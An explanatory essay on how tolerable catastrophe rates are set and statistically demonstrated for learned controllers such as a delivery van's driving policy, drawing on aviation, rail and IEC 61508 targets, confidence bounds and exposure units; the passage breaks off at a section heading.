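# Tolerable catastrophe rates in learned control and how to demonstrate them statistically

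## What it means to set and show a catastrophe rate

A tolerable catastrophe rate is the highest frequency of disastrous failure that a standard, a regulator or a designer accepts from a machine. Aircraft builders and railway engineers have worked with such rates for decades. They are harder to set, and much harder to check, for a machine that runs on a *learned controller*, which is a rule for choosing actions that its makers fitted to data or experience instead of writing by hand. When the rule is a large neural network, nobody can find its faults by reading it line by line, so its makers have to estimate the rate statistically from its observed behaviour.

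In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) explain why makers of robots and automated vehicles do not achieve a catastrophe rate of zero. A proof of perfect safety has to cover every situation the machine could meet, and the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. They know of no automated vehicle shown to be crash-free in real traffic. They propose proving instead that the remaining risk is below a threshold, and lowering the threshold as the system improves. This approach requires someone to choose the threshold and show that the machine meets it.

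### A delivery van and its policy

For example, a computer might drive a small electric van that carries parcels from a depot to customers. Ten times a second, it receives camera images, speed and position, and outputs a steering angle and a command to the motor or the brakes. The *policy* is the mapping from what the van observes to what it does. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to end, here a trip from the depot to a customer's door that covers 5 miles and takes about 15 minutes. A *trajectory* is the full record of one episode, with every situation and every command in order. Traffic, weather and pedestrians differ from trip to trip, so the same policy can produce many different trajectories, some far more likely than others.

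The van's makers train the policy by reinforcement learning: an algorithm runs it through a great many episodes, usually in simulation, and adjusts it to raise a score. The makers attach a number, the reward, to each step of the trip, and the sum of the rewards over the episode is the *return*. In the standard form, which Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also use, the algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest expected return

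J(π) = E[ r(x₀, a₀) + r(x₁, a₁) + … + r(x_T−1, a_T−1) ],

where x is the situation at each step, a the action, r the reward and T the number of steps. The E stands for an average over everything that chance can vary, here the starting conditions and the random disturbances along the way.

An average is a convenient target because it is a single number, and a modest sample of episodes is enough to estimate it accurately when returns stay within a narrow range. It also suits tasks in which a bad run does no harm. *Trial without Error* (2017), which is about keeping learning systems safe during training, notes that researchers do not care if a program dies millions of times while it masters an Atari game.

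### How a better average can bring more crashes

Suppose the van earns 100 points for delivering a parcel, loses 1 point for every minute on the road, and scores −1,000 for a trip that ends in a serious crash. Training has produced two candidate policies, one that keeps well clear of parked cars and waits for wide gaps at junctions, and another that squeezes past the cars and takes narrow gaps. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and a real van would have to do far better than either policy.

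| | Cautious policy | Brisk policy |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per trip | 20 | 15 |
| Return of a trip without a crash | 80 | 85 |
| Probability of a crash per trip | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average return per trip | 80.0 | 83.9 |
| Expected crashes in 100,000 trips | 1 | 100 |

An algorithm that maximizes average return will choose the brisk policy, which crashes a hundred times as often. The average weights each crash by its small probability, so crashes subtract only about one point per trip, while driving faster adds five. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020) write in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* that maximizing the expected payoff ignores low-probability catastrophic events, which is a little too strong because the average does count them.

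The same thing happens in a toy problem in *Replay For Safety* (2021). The map is a 4 by 6 grid with a cliff, and each move fails one time in ten. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run return of every available action, produced a policy that walks along the edge, which is the path with the highest expected return and also the most dangerous one. A changed training scheme led to a safer path with a slightly lower return. Two older methods for avoiding risk produced either the same walk along the edge or policies so pessimistic that the agent jumped off the cliff at once.

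In the van example, a bigger penalty flips the ranking once a crashed trip scores below about −5,000, but it doesn't set the crash rate. It only sets how many minutes of driving a crash is worth, and the resulting crash rate depends on what else the policy can gain. The right penalty is also hard to find. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a small drone to fly to changing targets among moving obstacles, and added penalties for collisions and close approaches to the ordinary algorithm's score. The policy still gave up safety for higher return, and larger penalties made training unstable, though they say more careful tuning might have helped. In a squatting task for a humanoid robot, a well-chosen penalty did about as well as their own method, which limits violations directly. They found that the right penalty depended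 heavily on the task, and they had no clear way to choose it beforehand.

### Catastrophe as a yes-or-no event

To limit catastrophes directly, the makers must first decide what counts as one. For the van, suppose it is a collision that kills or seriously injures a person. Each trip then scores 1 if such a collision happens and 0 if it does not. A trip with only a scraped mirror or a near miss scores 0. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used the same scoring for a simulated racing car, where any collision with a wall was a 1, and for a simulated humanoid, where a 1 meant that the head had dropped below a set height. He et al. define a system's remaining risk using the same zeros and ones.

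The average of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. If C is the van's score on this test, then p = E[C] is the probability of catastrophe on one trip, and the makers estimate it by dividing the number of catastrophic trips by the total number of trips. The average of a cost that can take other values does not give this probability. If a rule allows a van one dollar of damage per trip on average, a van that does exactly one dollar of damage on every trip meets it, and so does a van that does a million dollars of damage once in a million trips. Vignola and colleagues, who limit an expected accumulated cost of this kind, state that their limit guarantees nothing about individual trajectories.

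Counting each outcome as zero or one ignores severity, since a crash with one victim counts the same as a crash with five. Researchers also choose what counts as a catastrophe, so a published failure rate means little unless the reader knows which event they counted. *Trial without Error* includes a toy case in which the Pong paddle strays too close to the bottom of the screen, though this does no harm in the ordinary game. Mestres and colleagues counted a violation whenever their drone came within 10 centimetres of an obstacle, whether or not it touched the obstacle.

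### Probability per trip, rate per hour

A probability applies to a single trial, such as one trip, and lies between 0 and 1. A rate is the expected number of events per unit of exposure, and the *exposure unit* can be an hour, a mile or anything else that accumulates as the van works. The brisk policy has a crash probability of 0.001 per trip. Since a trip takes a quarter of an hour and covers 5 miles, this corresponds to 0.004 crashes per hour (one in 250 hours), or one crash in 5,000 miles.

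For short exposures the two are nearly interchangeable, and people slide from one to the other without harm. For long exposures they part. If crashes strike independently and at a constant rate λ, the probability of at least one crash in a time t is

p = 1 − e^(−λt).

This gives a probability of 0.0009995, or about 0.001, for one trip and 3.1% for an eight-hour shift. Over 1,000 hours, the expected number of crashes is 4, and the probability of at least one is 98%. A rate that looks tiny per trip can therefore make a crash almost certain over a fleet's working life.

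### The probability of failure and the confidence in it

The makers can observe only test trips, not p itself. Suppose they freeze the brisk policy after some improvements, run 3,000 trips with it and record no catastrophe. They may then report that its probability of catastrophe is "at most one in a thousand, at 95% confidence". The one in a thousand is an upper limit on p, and the 95% is the confidence in that limit.

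One in a thousand is a bound on the van's *failure probability* on the road, while 95% is the *confidence level* of the test. If the true failure probability were one in a thousand, the van would still have about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trips without a catastrophe, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If the true probability were higher, that chance would be smaller. Engineers who validate control systems by sampling interpret confidence this way. In *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026), a confidence of 1 − β means that if the whole validation were repeated many times, the bound would hold in at least a fraction 1 − β of the repetitions.

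The makers can change the confidence level or the limit on the catastrophe rate without changing the other. Running about 4,600 clean trips instead of 3,000 would raise the confidence from 95% to 99% for the same limit of one in a thousand, without making the van any safer. A worse mistake is to think 95% confidence means that 5% of trips end badly, or that the van is 95% safe. Strictly, it doesn't even mean that this particular van has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because that claim requires a belief, formed before the test, about how safe the van was.

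*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) calls this arrangement "two layers of probability". Both layers appear in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026), where a candidate policy for an autonomous racing car passes only if an upper confidence bound on its failure probability stays below a separately chosen limit, 5% in the reported race. The notation can confuse newcomers because Mestres and colleagues use δ for the permitted failure probability, while Vignola and colleagues use it for the chance that the guarantee itself does not hold.

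A confidence level accounts only for chance in which trips were sampled. It is valid only if the test trips are independent of one another and resemble the trips the van will make in service. Three thousand clean trips in dry summer weather support no bound for January, at any confidence level. The makers must also test on trips that were not used to build the policy. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* makes this independence a formal assumption and draws fresh simulated scenarios for validation. Those scenarios come from a model inferred from data, so the bound applies to failure under that model, and the stated confidence does not account for errors in the model.

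### Four questions

The makers of the van, and anyone who has to license it, now face four questions.

Statistics cannot determine what catastrophe rate is tolerable, so someone has to judge it. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company which decides that one accident where its car is at fault outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. That judgement sets the limit at one such accident per 100 million miles, because at any higher rate the company would do better not to deploy the car. The public can also make the judgement. In a survey cited by He and colleagues, half of the respondents would accept automated vehicles with a crash rate below 5 in 10 million "per population".

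A catastrophe limit needs a unit, and different fields use different ones. He and colleagues list that figure alongside limits for aircraft, which are set per flight hour, and for robots that handle objects, where the limit is one failure in 10,000 items. Nobody can tell which of these limits is the strictest until someone works out how many items, hours or people make a fair comparison.

Uesato and colleagues point out that showing by plain testing that a system meets a limit of one catastrophe in N trials takes at least N trials. Their imaginary company would therefore have to drive at least 100 million miles before it could have reasonable confidence in its car.

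One way to include the limit in learning is to add a penalty to the score, but this has the problem already described. Brázdil and colleagues instead search for the highest expected payoff only among policies whose probability of failure stays below a given threshold. With a limit of one crash in 10,000 trips, such an algorithm would reject the brisk policy no matter how many minutes it saved.

The failure rates accepted today differ greatly between fields. Reinforcement learning researchers often accept percent-level failure rates per episode, while the aviation target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

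## Where one failure per billion hours comes from

The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours goes back to Concorde. It applies to each way of failing separately, and the limit for a whole aircraft is much looser. The US Federal Aviation Administration recounts the figure's history in an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its circular AC 25.1309-1B on how makers of large aircraft can show that their systems are safe enough.

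### From one in a million to one in a billion

In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority wrote a safety standard for Concorde. It took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. It also estimated, roughly, that a tenth of those accidents came from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems, as opposed to pilots, weather and everything else. It concluded that Concorde's systems should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours:

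10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

This limit covers all the catastrophic system failures of an aircraft added together. To check it, engineers would have to analyse every hazard and sum the results, which the authority found onerous and somewhat impractical. It therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic *failure conditions* and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

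A failure condition is a state caused by one or more failures or errors, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. The figure of one hundred failure conditions was an assumption, and nobody had counted them. The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has kept the Concorde values since.

Britain's military regulators give the same last step in RA 1230, *Design Safety Targets*, but they present the 10⁻⁷ as a finding from past accidents with technical causes and omit the one-in-a-million figure. They also warn that the assumption of a hundred conditions may not suit every design, since a simple drone may have fewer and a complex military aircraft more. For certified drones of up to 5,670 kg, their benchmark is between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per condition, and the 10⁻⁶ figure assumes no more than ten catastrophic conditions.

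The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to each failure condition separately, so the rate for the whole aircraft can be much higher. Suppose a manufacturer builds 1,000 aircraft of one type and each flies 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 6% chance of occurring in the fleet's lifetime. A hundred such conditions would together cause about six catastrophes on average. Reading 10⁻⁹ as the aircraft's crash rate would therefore understate it by a factor of a hundred, even before counting accidents that the systems did not cause. The FAA states that its values are not accident-rate goals or expectations.

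### The severity ladder

The FAA requires worse failure conditions to be rarer, and catastrophic conditions are the most severe class. It sets no limit on the probability of failures that don't affect safety, such as a broken entertainment screen. For the rest, it pairs four severity classes with four probability terms.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Upper limit per flight hour |
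|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable: may happen once or more in the life of each aircraft | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, distress and possibly injuries among passengers | Remote: not expected for each aircraft, but may happen several times across a number of them | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote: may happen a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁷ |
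| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: not expected in the life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁹ |

Each step up in severity divides the permitted frequency by a hundred. Engineers therefore count events in four severity classes instead of using a single yes-or-no category, though the most severe class still covers everything from two deaths to the death of everyone on board.

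The limits are averages. An engineer predicts how many times a condition will occur over the working lives of all aircraft of a type and divides by the total hours they will fly. The limits are also approximate. The FAA asks for a probability "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ and accepts a factor of three, so a calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ can pass.

Meeting the number is not enough, because the FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. The FAA makes an exception for a failure that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree simply would not happen, and it forbids manufacturers to use probabilities to argue for the exception. It also does not accept a calculation of 10⁻⁹ for a condition that experience shows can occur.

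### Design errors have no assigned probability

This arithmetic suits parts that break at random. Engineers can run a thousand pumps until they fail, estimate a pump's failure rate and combine it with the rates of other parts. A mistake in a program is different because every copy contains it from the first day.

Engineers used to find design errors by testing a system exhaustively and inspecting it directly, and the FAA still accepts this for simple systems. For complex ones, it considers exhaustive testing impossible or impractical and instead accepts *development assurance*, a planned programme to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The more severe the possible effects of a failure, the more rigorous the programme has to be. For software, the FAA refers manufacturers to DO-178, an industry development standard. This process doesn't require manufacturers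 to show by calculation that the software will fail less than once in a billion hours.

*Design Safety Targets*, from the British military regulators, states that software failures "cannot be assigned a predicted failure probability". The regulators still expect the numerical target to inform the choice of how rigorously the software must be developed.

A learned policy is more like software than a pump. It doesn't wear out, and if the delivery van's policy mistakes a pushchair for a shadow under certain lighting, it may do so every time it receives the same images. Aviation's figure of one failure per billion hours was never a test that software had to pass, so it was never one for neural networks either. Whether development assurance can be adapted to learned components is a separate problem, which the discussion of redundancy and monitors returns to.

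It can still make sense to give software a failure rate, because the situations a fixed program meets arrive partly by chance, and so its failures do too. In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) reports a consensus that engineers may estimate the reliability of software from its operating record, provided its failures behave like independent trials or arrive at a constant rate. He adds that these conditions are often hard to establish for real programs. A probability of catastrophe per trip for the van rests on the same reasoning and conditions.

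### Rail targets and safety integrity levels

European rail law uses the same figure of 10⁻⁹ for technical systems. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) distinguishes a *catastrophic accident*, "typically affecting a large number of people and resulting in multiple fatalities", from a *critical accident*, which typically affects a very small number of people and kills at least one.

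If a function's failure could credibly lead directly to a catastrophic accident, the supplier has to show that the failure is "highly improbable", or at most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. For a critical accident, the failure must be "improbable", or at most 10⁻⁷ per operating hour. "Directly" means that no further failure has to happen first. Once the supplier has demonstrated the relevant figure, the risk "does not have to be reduced further". Design errors count as systematic failures, which recur under a particular combination of inputs or conditions. Here too, the supplier must control these through suitable safety and quality processes instead of meeting a probability limit.

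The European Commission limits these figures to electrical, electronic and programmable systems. They may not serve as targets for purely mechanical systems or for a country's whole railway, and they apply only to hazards that established codes of practice or comparison with an existing system do not already cover. A supplier can work to a looser figure if a barrier outside the system, such as an operating rule, achieves the same safety. The Commission renamed the figures "harmonised design targets" so that people would not confuse them with the acceptable risk of the railway as a whole.

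The targets still appear to be in force. In August 2026, *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment*, a web page of the EU's railway agency (ERA), still presented them as part of the rules for anyone who changes a member state's railway system. The agency's glossary entry *Highly improbable* gives the same definition, 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, and lists the 2015 regulation as the last document to update it. Neither page is a formal statement of legal status.

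Outside aviation and rail, many engineers use IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. It grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4. Ladkin gives the 2010 edition's upper limits.

| Level | Function that works continuously: failures per hour | Function that works on demand: failures per demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 10⁻⁵ | below 10⁻¹ |
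| SIL 2 | below 10⁻⁶ | below 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | below 10⁻⁸ | below 10⁻⁴ |

The right-hand column is for equipment that acts only on demand, such as the protection system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The two columns nearly agree for a system that has to act about once a year. With one demand every 8,760 hours, one failure in 10,000 demands is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, close to the continuous limit for SIL 4.

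Even that limit is ten times looser than the aviation and rail figure. The standard's numbers apply only to random failures, and they cover whole safety functions, including hardware. As Ladkin notes, the standard sets no explicit numerical requirement of this sort for software, because it classes all software failures as systematic, though he does not necessarily support the distinction between random and systematic failures.

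### What makes a rate tolerable

The calculation for Concorde started from the accident record of its day, so it rests on a judgement that a new machine should be at least as safe as those already in use. The FAA had a similar aim when it introduced probabilities in 1982. Aircraft were gaining more systems whose failure could be catastrophic, and the agency did not want these additions to make a catastrophic accident more likely.

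The European Commission applies the same principle to rail more openly. A member state may demand a stricter figure than 10⁻⁹ through a national rule if it needs one to maintain its existing level of safety, and a supplier may use a looser figure if it can show that this still maintains that level. The principle is practical because it replaces an argument about ethics with a check of the records. But it also accepts whatever risk people were already living with, and it can't be applied to a machine that has no predecessor. The van's predecessor is the human driver, whose record raises its own difficulties.

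British practice also relies on keeping risk *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). Whoever is responsible for a machine must keep reducing its risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. *Design Safety Targets* places ALARP alongside the numerical targets. Those who own the risk to life use both ALARP and separate tolerability criteria to judge whether an aircraft remains safe to operate. A rail supplier that has demonstrated 10⁻⁹ under the European regulation can stop there, but under ALARP it would have to make a further improvement if that improvement was cheap. ALARP also needs an upper limit on risk, because on its own it could allow a very dangerous machine whose faults were expensive to fix.

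The objective for fatal accidents can also be compared with the ordinary risk of death. The International Federation of Airworthiness points out that a life of 100 years lasts roughly 876,000 hours, and considers this consistent with an objective of one fatal accident per million hours. If everyone on board dies in a fatal accident, an hour of flying at that rate is about as dangerous as an average hour of a very long life, so flying roughly doubles passengers' risk of death while they are in the air. The added risk over a year is small only because most people fly so little, and twenty hours of flying would add a risk of 2 in 100,000.

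The comparison understates how much flying adds to a younger passenger's risk. Most deaths come in old age, so a 30-year-old's natural risk of death per hour is well below the lifetime average, and a flight raises it by a larger proportion. The comparison also gives only the figure of 10⁻⁶ per hour for fatal accidents from all causes. To get from there to 10⁻⁹, someone still has to decide what share to assign to the aircraft's systems and how many ways those systems can fail.

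### The objection that nobody can observe it

A sceptic can fairly call 10⁻⁹ a convention, because it was derived from an order-of-magnitude accident rate (one per million hours), a rough estimate of the share caused by system failures (a tenth) and an assumed number of failure conditions (a hundred). The FAA concedes that data on component failures are not usually precise enough for accurate estimates of the final probabilities. Nobody can check the rate by observing aircraft in service either. Airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. If the average flight lasted two hours, the world's airlines would need about 13 years to accumulate a billion hours, and any one type of aircraft would need far longer. Demonstrating the rate by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 3 billion hours without a failure.

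The British military regulators say the number is meant to drive a safe design. Once a failure condition has a limit, designers can divide that limit among the systems that contribute to the condition, which gives each system's engineers a budget to meet. The regulators describe this as a one-way process. If a design is already certified under a civil standard, nobody has to work backwards through the whole aircraft to prove how much each condition contributes to the total.

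A target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is useful for hardware. A single valve that fails once in 100,000 hours exceeds that limit, so the engineer has to add a second, independent means of doing the same job. This improves the aircraft even if the true failure rate turns out to be three times the calculated one. The engineer can tell that the backup is needed because somebody has measured the valve's failure rate.

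Dividing a failure budget among components is a much weaker justification for a rate of 10⁻⁹ when the controller is learned. The van's makers have test records for the brakes and sensors, but no component data can support the figure they assign to the policy. They may write 10⁻⁹ beside it, but they can no longer use the number to decide what to change.

The FAA also defends keeping the Concorde values on the grounds that aircraft designed under its guidance have proved acceptably safe in service. That record is evidence for the guidance as a whole, including the ban on catastrophic single failures and the assurance of software, but it can't show how much the 10⁻⁹ figure contributed. A different industry that adopted the figure without the rest of the guidance could not expect the same record.

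### Accident rates in service

The accident record provides at least a check on the total. IATA counted 51 accidents in 2025, eight of them fatal, with 394 deaths on board. The number of fatal accidents varies from year to year. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) shows one in 2023 and seven in 2024, so five-year averages are a better guide. The average improved from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

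IATA's figures are per flight. The table below converts them to rates per hour, assuming two hours per flight, and shows how many events each rate would produce in a year with as much flying as 2025, about 77 million hours.

| Rate | Per flight hour | Events in a year like 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents, as assumed for Concorde | 10⁻⁶ | 77 |
| Fatal accidents observed, 2012–2016 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 |
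| Limit for all catastrophic system failures together | 10⁻⁷ | 8 |
| Fatal accidents observed, 2021–2025 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 |
| Limit for one catastrophic failure condition | 10⁻⁹ | 0.08 |

Fatal accidents from all causes are now about as rare as the Concorde standard required for those caused by system failures alone. System failures cannot have caused all of them, so the rate of fatal accidents from system failures is probably below the limit of 10⁻⁷. A failure budget for aircraft systems does not cover accidents like the collision between an airliner and a helicopter that was one of the two deadliest of 2025. It also does not cover airport facilities, including rigid obstacles near runways, which IATA found contributed to 16% of that year's accidents.

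The match is loose because the rows count slightly different things. IATA's fatal accidents include some in which a single person dies on the ground, which the FAA would not class as catastrophic, and the Concorde figure was for "severe" accidents. We also can't confirm the limit for any single failure condition from the record. A condition ten times as frequent as permitted would cause less than one accident a year across the world's fleet, and to detect it, investigators would have to recognize the same cause in accidents years apart.

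The rate also depends on the assumed length of a flight. Assuming an hour and a half instead of two hours raises the rate for 2021–2025 from just below the Concorde limit to just above it, at 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

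## Per hour, per mile, per episode or per decision

A figure such as 10⁻⁹ means nothing without its unit of exposure. For example, an airline accident rate calculated per hour depends on the assumed length of a flight, but that assumption doesn't affect how safe the aircraft are. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall requirements for a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ "per hour, or per cycle". In aviation a cycle usually means one flight, but in control software it can mean one pass through the program. If a flight lasts two hours and the program runs ten times a second, the flight is 72,000 times as long as one pass.

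### From one decision to a whole trip

Suppose that every decision the van's policy makes has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe, independently of all the others. The van gets through one decision safely with probability 1 − p and through n decisions with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When np is small, P is almost exactly np. Multiplying out the bracket shows that np exceeds P by at most (np)²/2, which is about 5% of P when np is 0.1 and 0.5% when np is 0.01. For long exposures, np is still the expected number of catastrophes but no longer approximates P. When np is 1, P is about 63%.

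For tiny probabilities, then, converting a limit for a whole trip into a limit per decision is a matter of dividing by n. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did this at NASA for a flight-control program that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. The program receives ten inputs a second, which makes 10 × 3,600 × 10 = 360,000 inputs per mission, so the limit per input is

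p ≈ 10⁻⁹ ÷ 360,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵,

or one failure in about 360 trillion inputs. Their wider aim was to show that nobody could test for such a figure.

Mission length is easy to overlook. One failure in a billion ten-hour missions is one in ten billion hours, which is ten times as strict as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Butler and Finelli describe the traditional requirement as 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ "for 1 to 10 hour missions". In hourly terms, that range runs from 10⁻⁷ for a one-hour mission to 10⁻¹⁰ for a ten-hour mission, a factor of 1,000.

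A low failure rate per input can mean frequent failures over time. In one cited experiment, a program still failed on 0.077% of its inputs after programmers had removed six bugs. At ten inputs a second, it would fail about every two minutes, even though it handles more than 99.9% of inputs correctly.

### One limit for the van in four units

Suppose a regulator limits the van to one catastrophe per 100 million miles, the same limit as for Uesato and colleagues' imaginary car company. At 20 miles per hour and ten decisions a second, the van makes 36,000 decisions an hour and 9,000 on each 5-mile trip. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 2,400 hours of deliveries a year.

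| Exposure unit | Limit | One van's exposure in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mile | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 48,000 |
| Hour | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,400 |
| Trip (episode) | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 9,600 |
| Decision | 5.6 × 10⁻¹² | 86.4 million |

All four rows state the same limit, and multiplying it by the exposure gives 0.00048 catastrophes per van per year in each row. The limit can still look much stricter in one unit than in another. Per hour, the van's limit is twice the 10⁻⁷ that the Concorde standard allowed for all of an aircraft's catastrophic system failures together. But an airliner covers perhaps 500 miles in that hour, so per mile the van's limit is fifty times the airliner's. The per-mile comparison suits someone choosing how to reach a given place, while the per-hour comparison suits someone who spends a working day in the machine. Neither accounts for how many people one catastrophe would kill.

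The decision is the easiest unit to manipulate. If the van's makers slowed the policy from ten decisions a second to five, the same hourly limit would allow twice the catastrophe rate per decision, but the van would be no safer and might well be worse at avoiding pedestrians.

A thousand such vans would drive 48 million miles a year and, at the limit, would cause an average of 0.48 catastrophes a year. The probability of at least one is 38% in the first year and 99% over ten years. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US areas, already drives more miles than that each year. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from the 220.6 million it reported for the end of March. At that pace, about 200 million miles a year, the van's limit would allow an average of about two catastrophes a year.

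A regulator can also derive the per-mile limit from a limit on the whole fleet's risk. To keep the chance of any catastrophe in a year below 1% with 1,000 vans, the limit would have to be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, nearly fifty times as strict as before. The regulator would have to tighten it again each time the fleet grew.

### Risk that is not spread evenly

Dividing by miles or hours assumes that each mile or hour carries about the same risk. Flying is an exception, because much of its danger lies in take-off and landing. Suppose two types of aircraft each have a fault that causes a crash in one landing in 100 million. If the first type makes one-hour flights and the second makes ten-hour flights, their crash rates from the fault are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ per hour. Only the second meets the FAA's limit for a single failure condition, yet passengers on both face the same risk from the fault on every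 flight. A rate per flight would be the better measure for this fault, while a rate per hour would be better for a fault that could occur at any moment in the air.

Much of the risk on city streets is at junctions. Waymo estimates that, for human drivers on the roads it serves, collisions between vehicles at junctions make up about 40% of injury crashes. Suppose half of the van's risk comes from junctions, and its test routes have four per mile. If it exactly meets the limit of 10⁻⁸ per mile on those routes, the same policy will have twice the permitted rate on a route with twelve junctions per mile. Risk per mile also differs between cities. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, more than three times as many.

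Littlewood (2000) argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that when engineers speak of a program's reliability, they really mean its reliability in a particular environment. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) accepts that dividing crashes by miles corrects a central weakness of raw crash counts, but whether a comparison is valid still depends on geography and operating conditions.

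The usual remedy is to keep a separate rate for each kind of road and weight it by the miles the vehicle will drive there. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) suggests this for comparing automated vehicles with human drivers. The Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist came out of a working group of experts from universities, insurers and industry, and its lead author works at Waymo. The remedy needs mileage data for each kind of road, which are often harder to get than crash data.

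An average per decision hides even more variation in risk. If a wrong command could kill someone at only one of the van's 9,000 decisions on a typical trip, the policy can fail at that decision with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸, about 9,000 times the limit in the table, and still comply.

### Successive decisions are not independent

The formula for P also assumes that decisions are independent. The van moves less than a metre in a tenth of a second, so consecutive camera images are nearly identical, and a policy that misses a pushchair in one image will probably miss it in the next. Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico (1994), in *Modelling correlation among successive inputs in software dependability analysis*, call independence between successive runs of a program "often false" and warn that this assumption can lead to significant errors. Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Effects of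 Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, say that much of the published work on software reliability does not seriously address the problem.

The formula can overstate or understate the share of trips affected. Suppose the van's policy misreads one image in a million. If the misreadings were independent, about one trip in 110 would contain one. If they come in bursts of 30, each lasting three seconds, only about one trip in 3,300 is affected, and the formula overstates the share.

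But a single misreading rarely hurts anyone, because the next image corrects it. Suppose the van hits a pedestrian only after misreading ten images in a row, which takes a full second. If misreadings are independent, the chance that all ten images in a given run are misread is 10⁻⁶⁰, so such a crash would practically never happen. But if they come in bursts of 30, every burst is long enough, and the van may hit someone whenever a burst coincides with a pedestrian in its path. Assuming independence therefore hides practically all of the danger.

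Even when decisions depend on one another, the expected number of catastrophes over n decisions is np, where p is the average probability that a catastrophe begins at a given decision. The probability of at least one catastrophe is never greater than np. The van's makers can therefore use np as a cautious estimate of the risk for a trip or a fleet, but they cannot find p by counting misread images. They have to count catastrophes over whole trips and divide by the number of decisions, so the limit of 5.6 × 10⁻¹² per decision is a per-trip limit expressed in smaller units. Many learning algorithms also limit failures per episode during training.

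### Systems that act only on demand

Equipment that acts only on demand needs a limit per demand, as in IEC 61508. Littlewood's example is the software-based system that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. That system had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. An hourly rate would be a poor measure of its reliability because most hours include no demand.

The van might have an emergency brake of this kind, separate from the learned policy, which acts only when a collision is imminent. If the policy creates such an emergency d times per hour and the brake fails with probability q each time, then

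catastrophes per hour = d × q.

If emergencies occur once in 1,000 hours and the brake fails once in 1,000 demands, the rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, five times the van's limit. The makers could meet the limit by improving the brake to one failure in 5,000 demands or by making emergencies five times rarer. They should state q, because even a brake that never worked would have no failure in 99.9% of hours. They also have to measure q in the emergencies that really occur. If fog blinds both the policy and the brake's sensor, trials in clear weather will give a value far too low.

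Availability requirements use yet another unit, the fraction of time a system is out of action. Littlewood mentions an American air traffic control system that was to be out of action for no more than three seconds a year, or about one ten-millionth of the time. This limit doesn't specify a failure rate, because a single three-second outage and thirty outages of a tenth of a second would both meet it.

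### Miles per crash and crashes per mile

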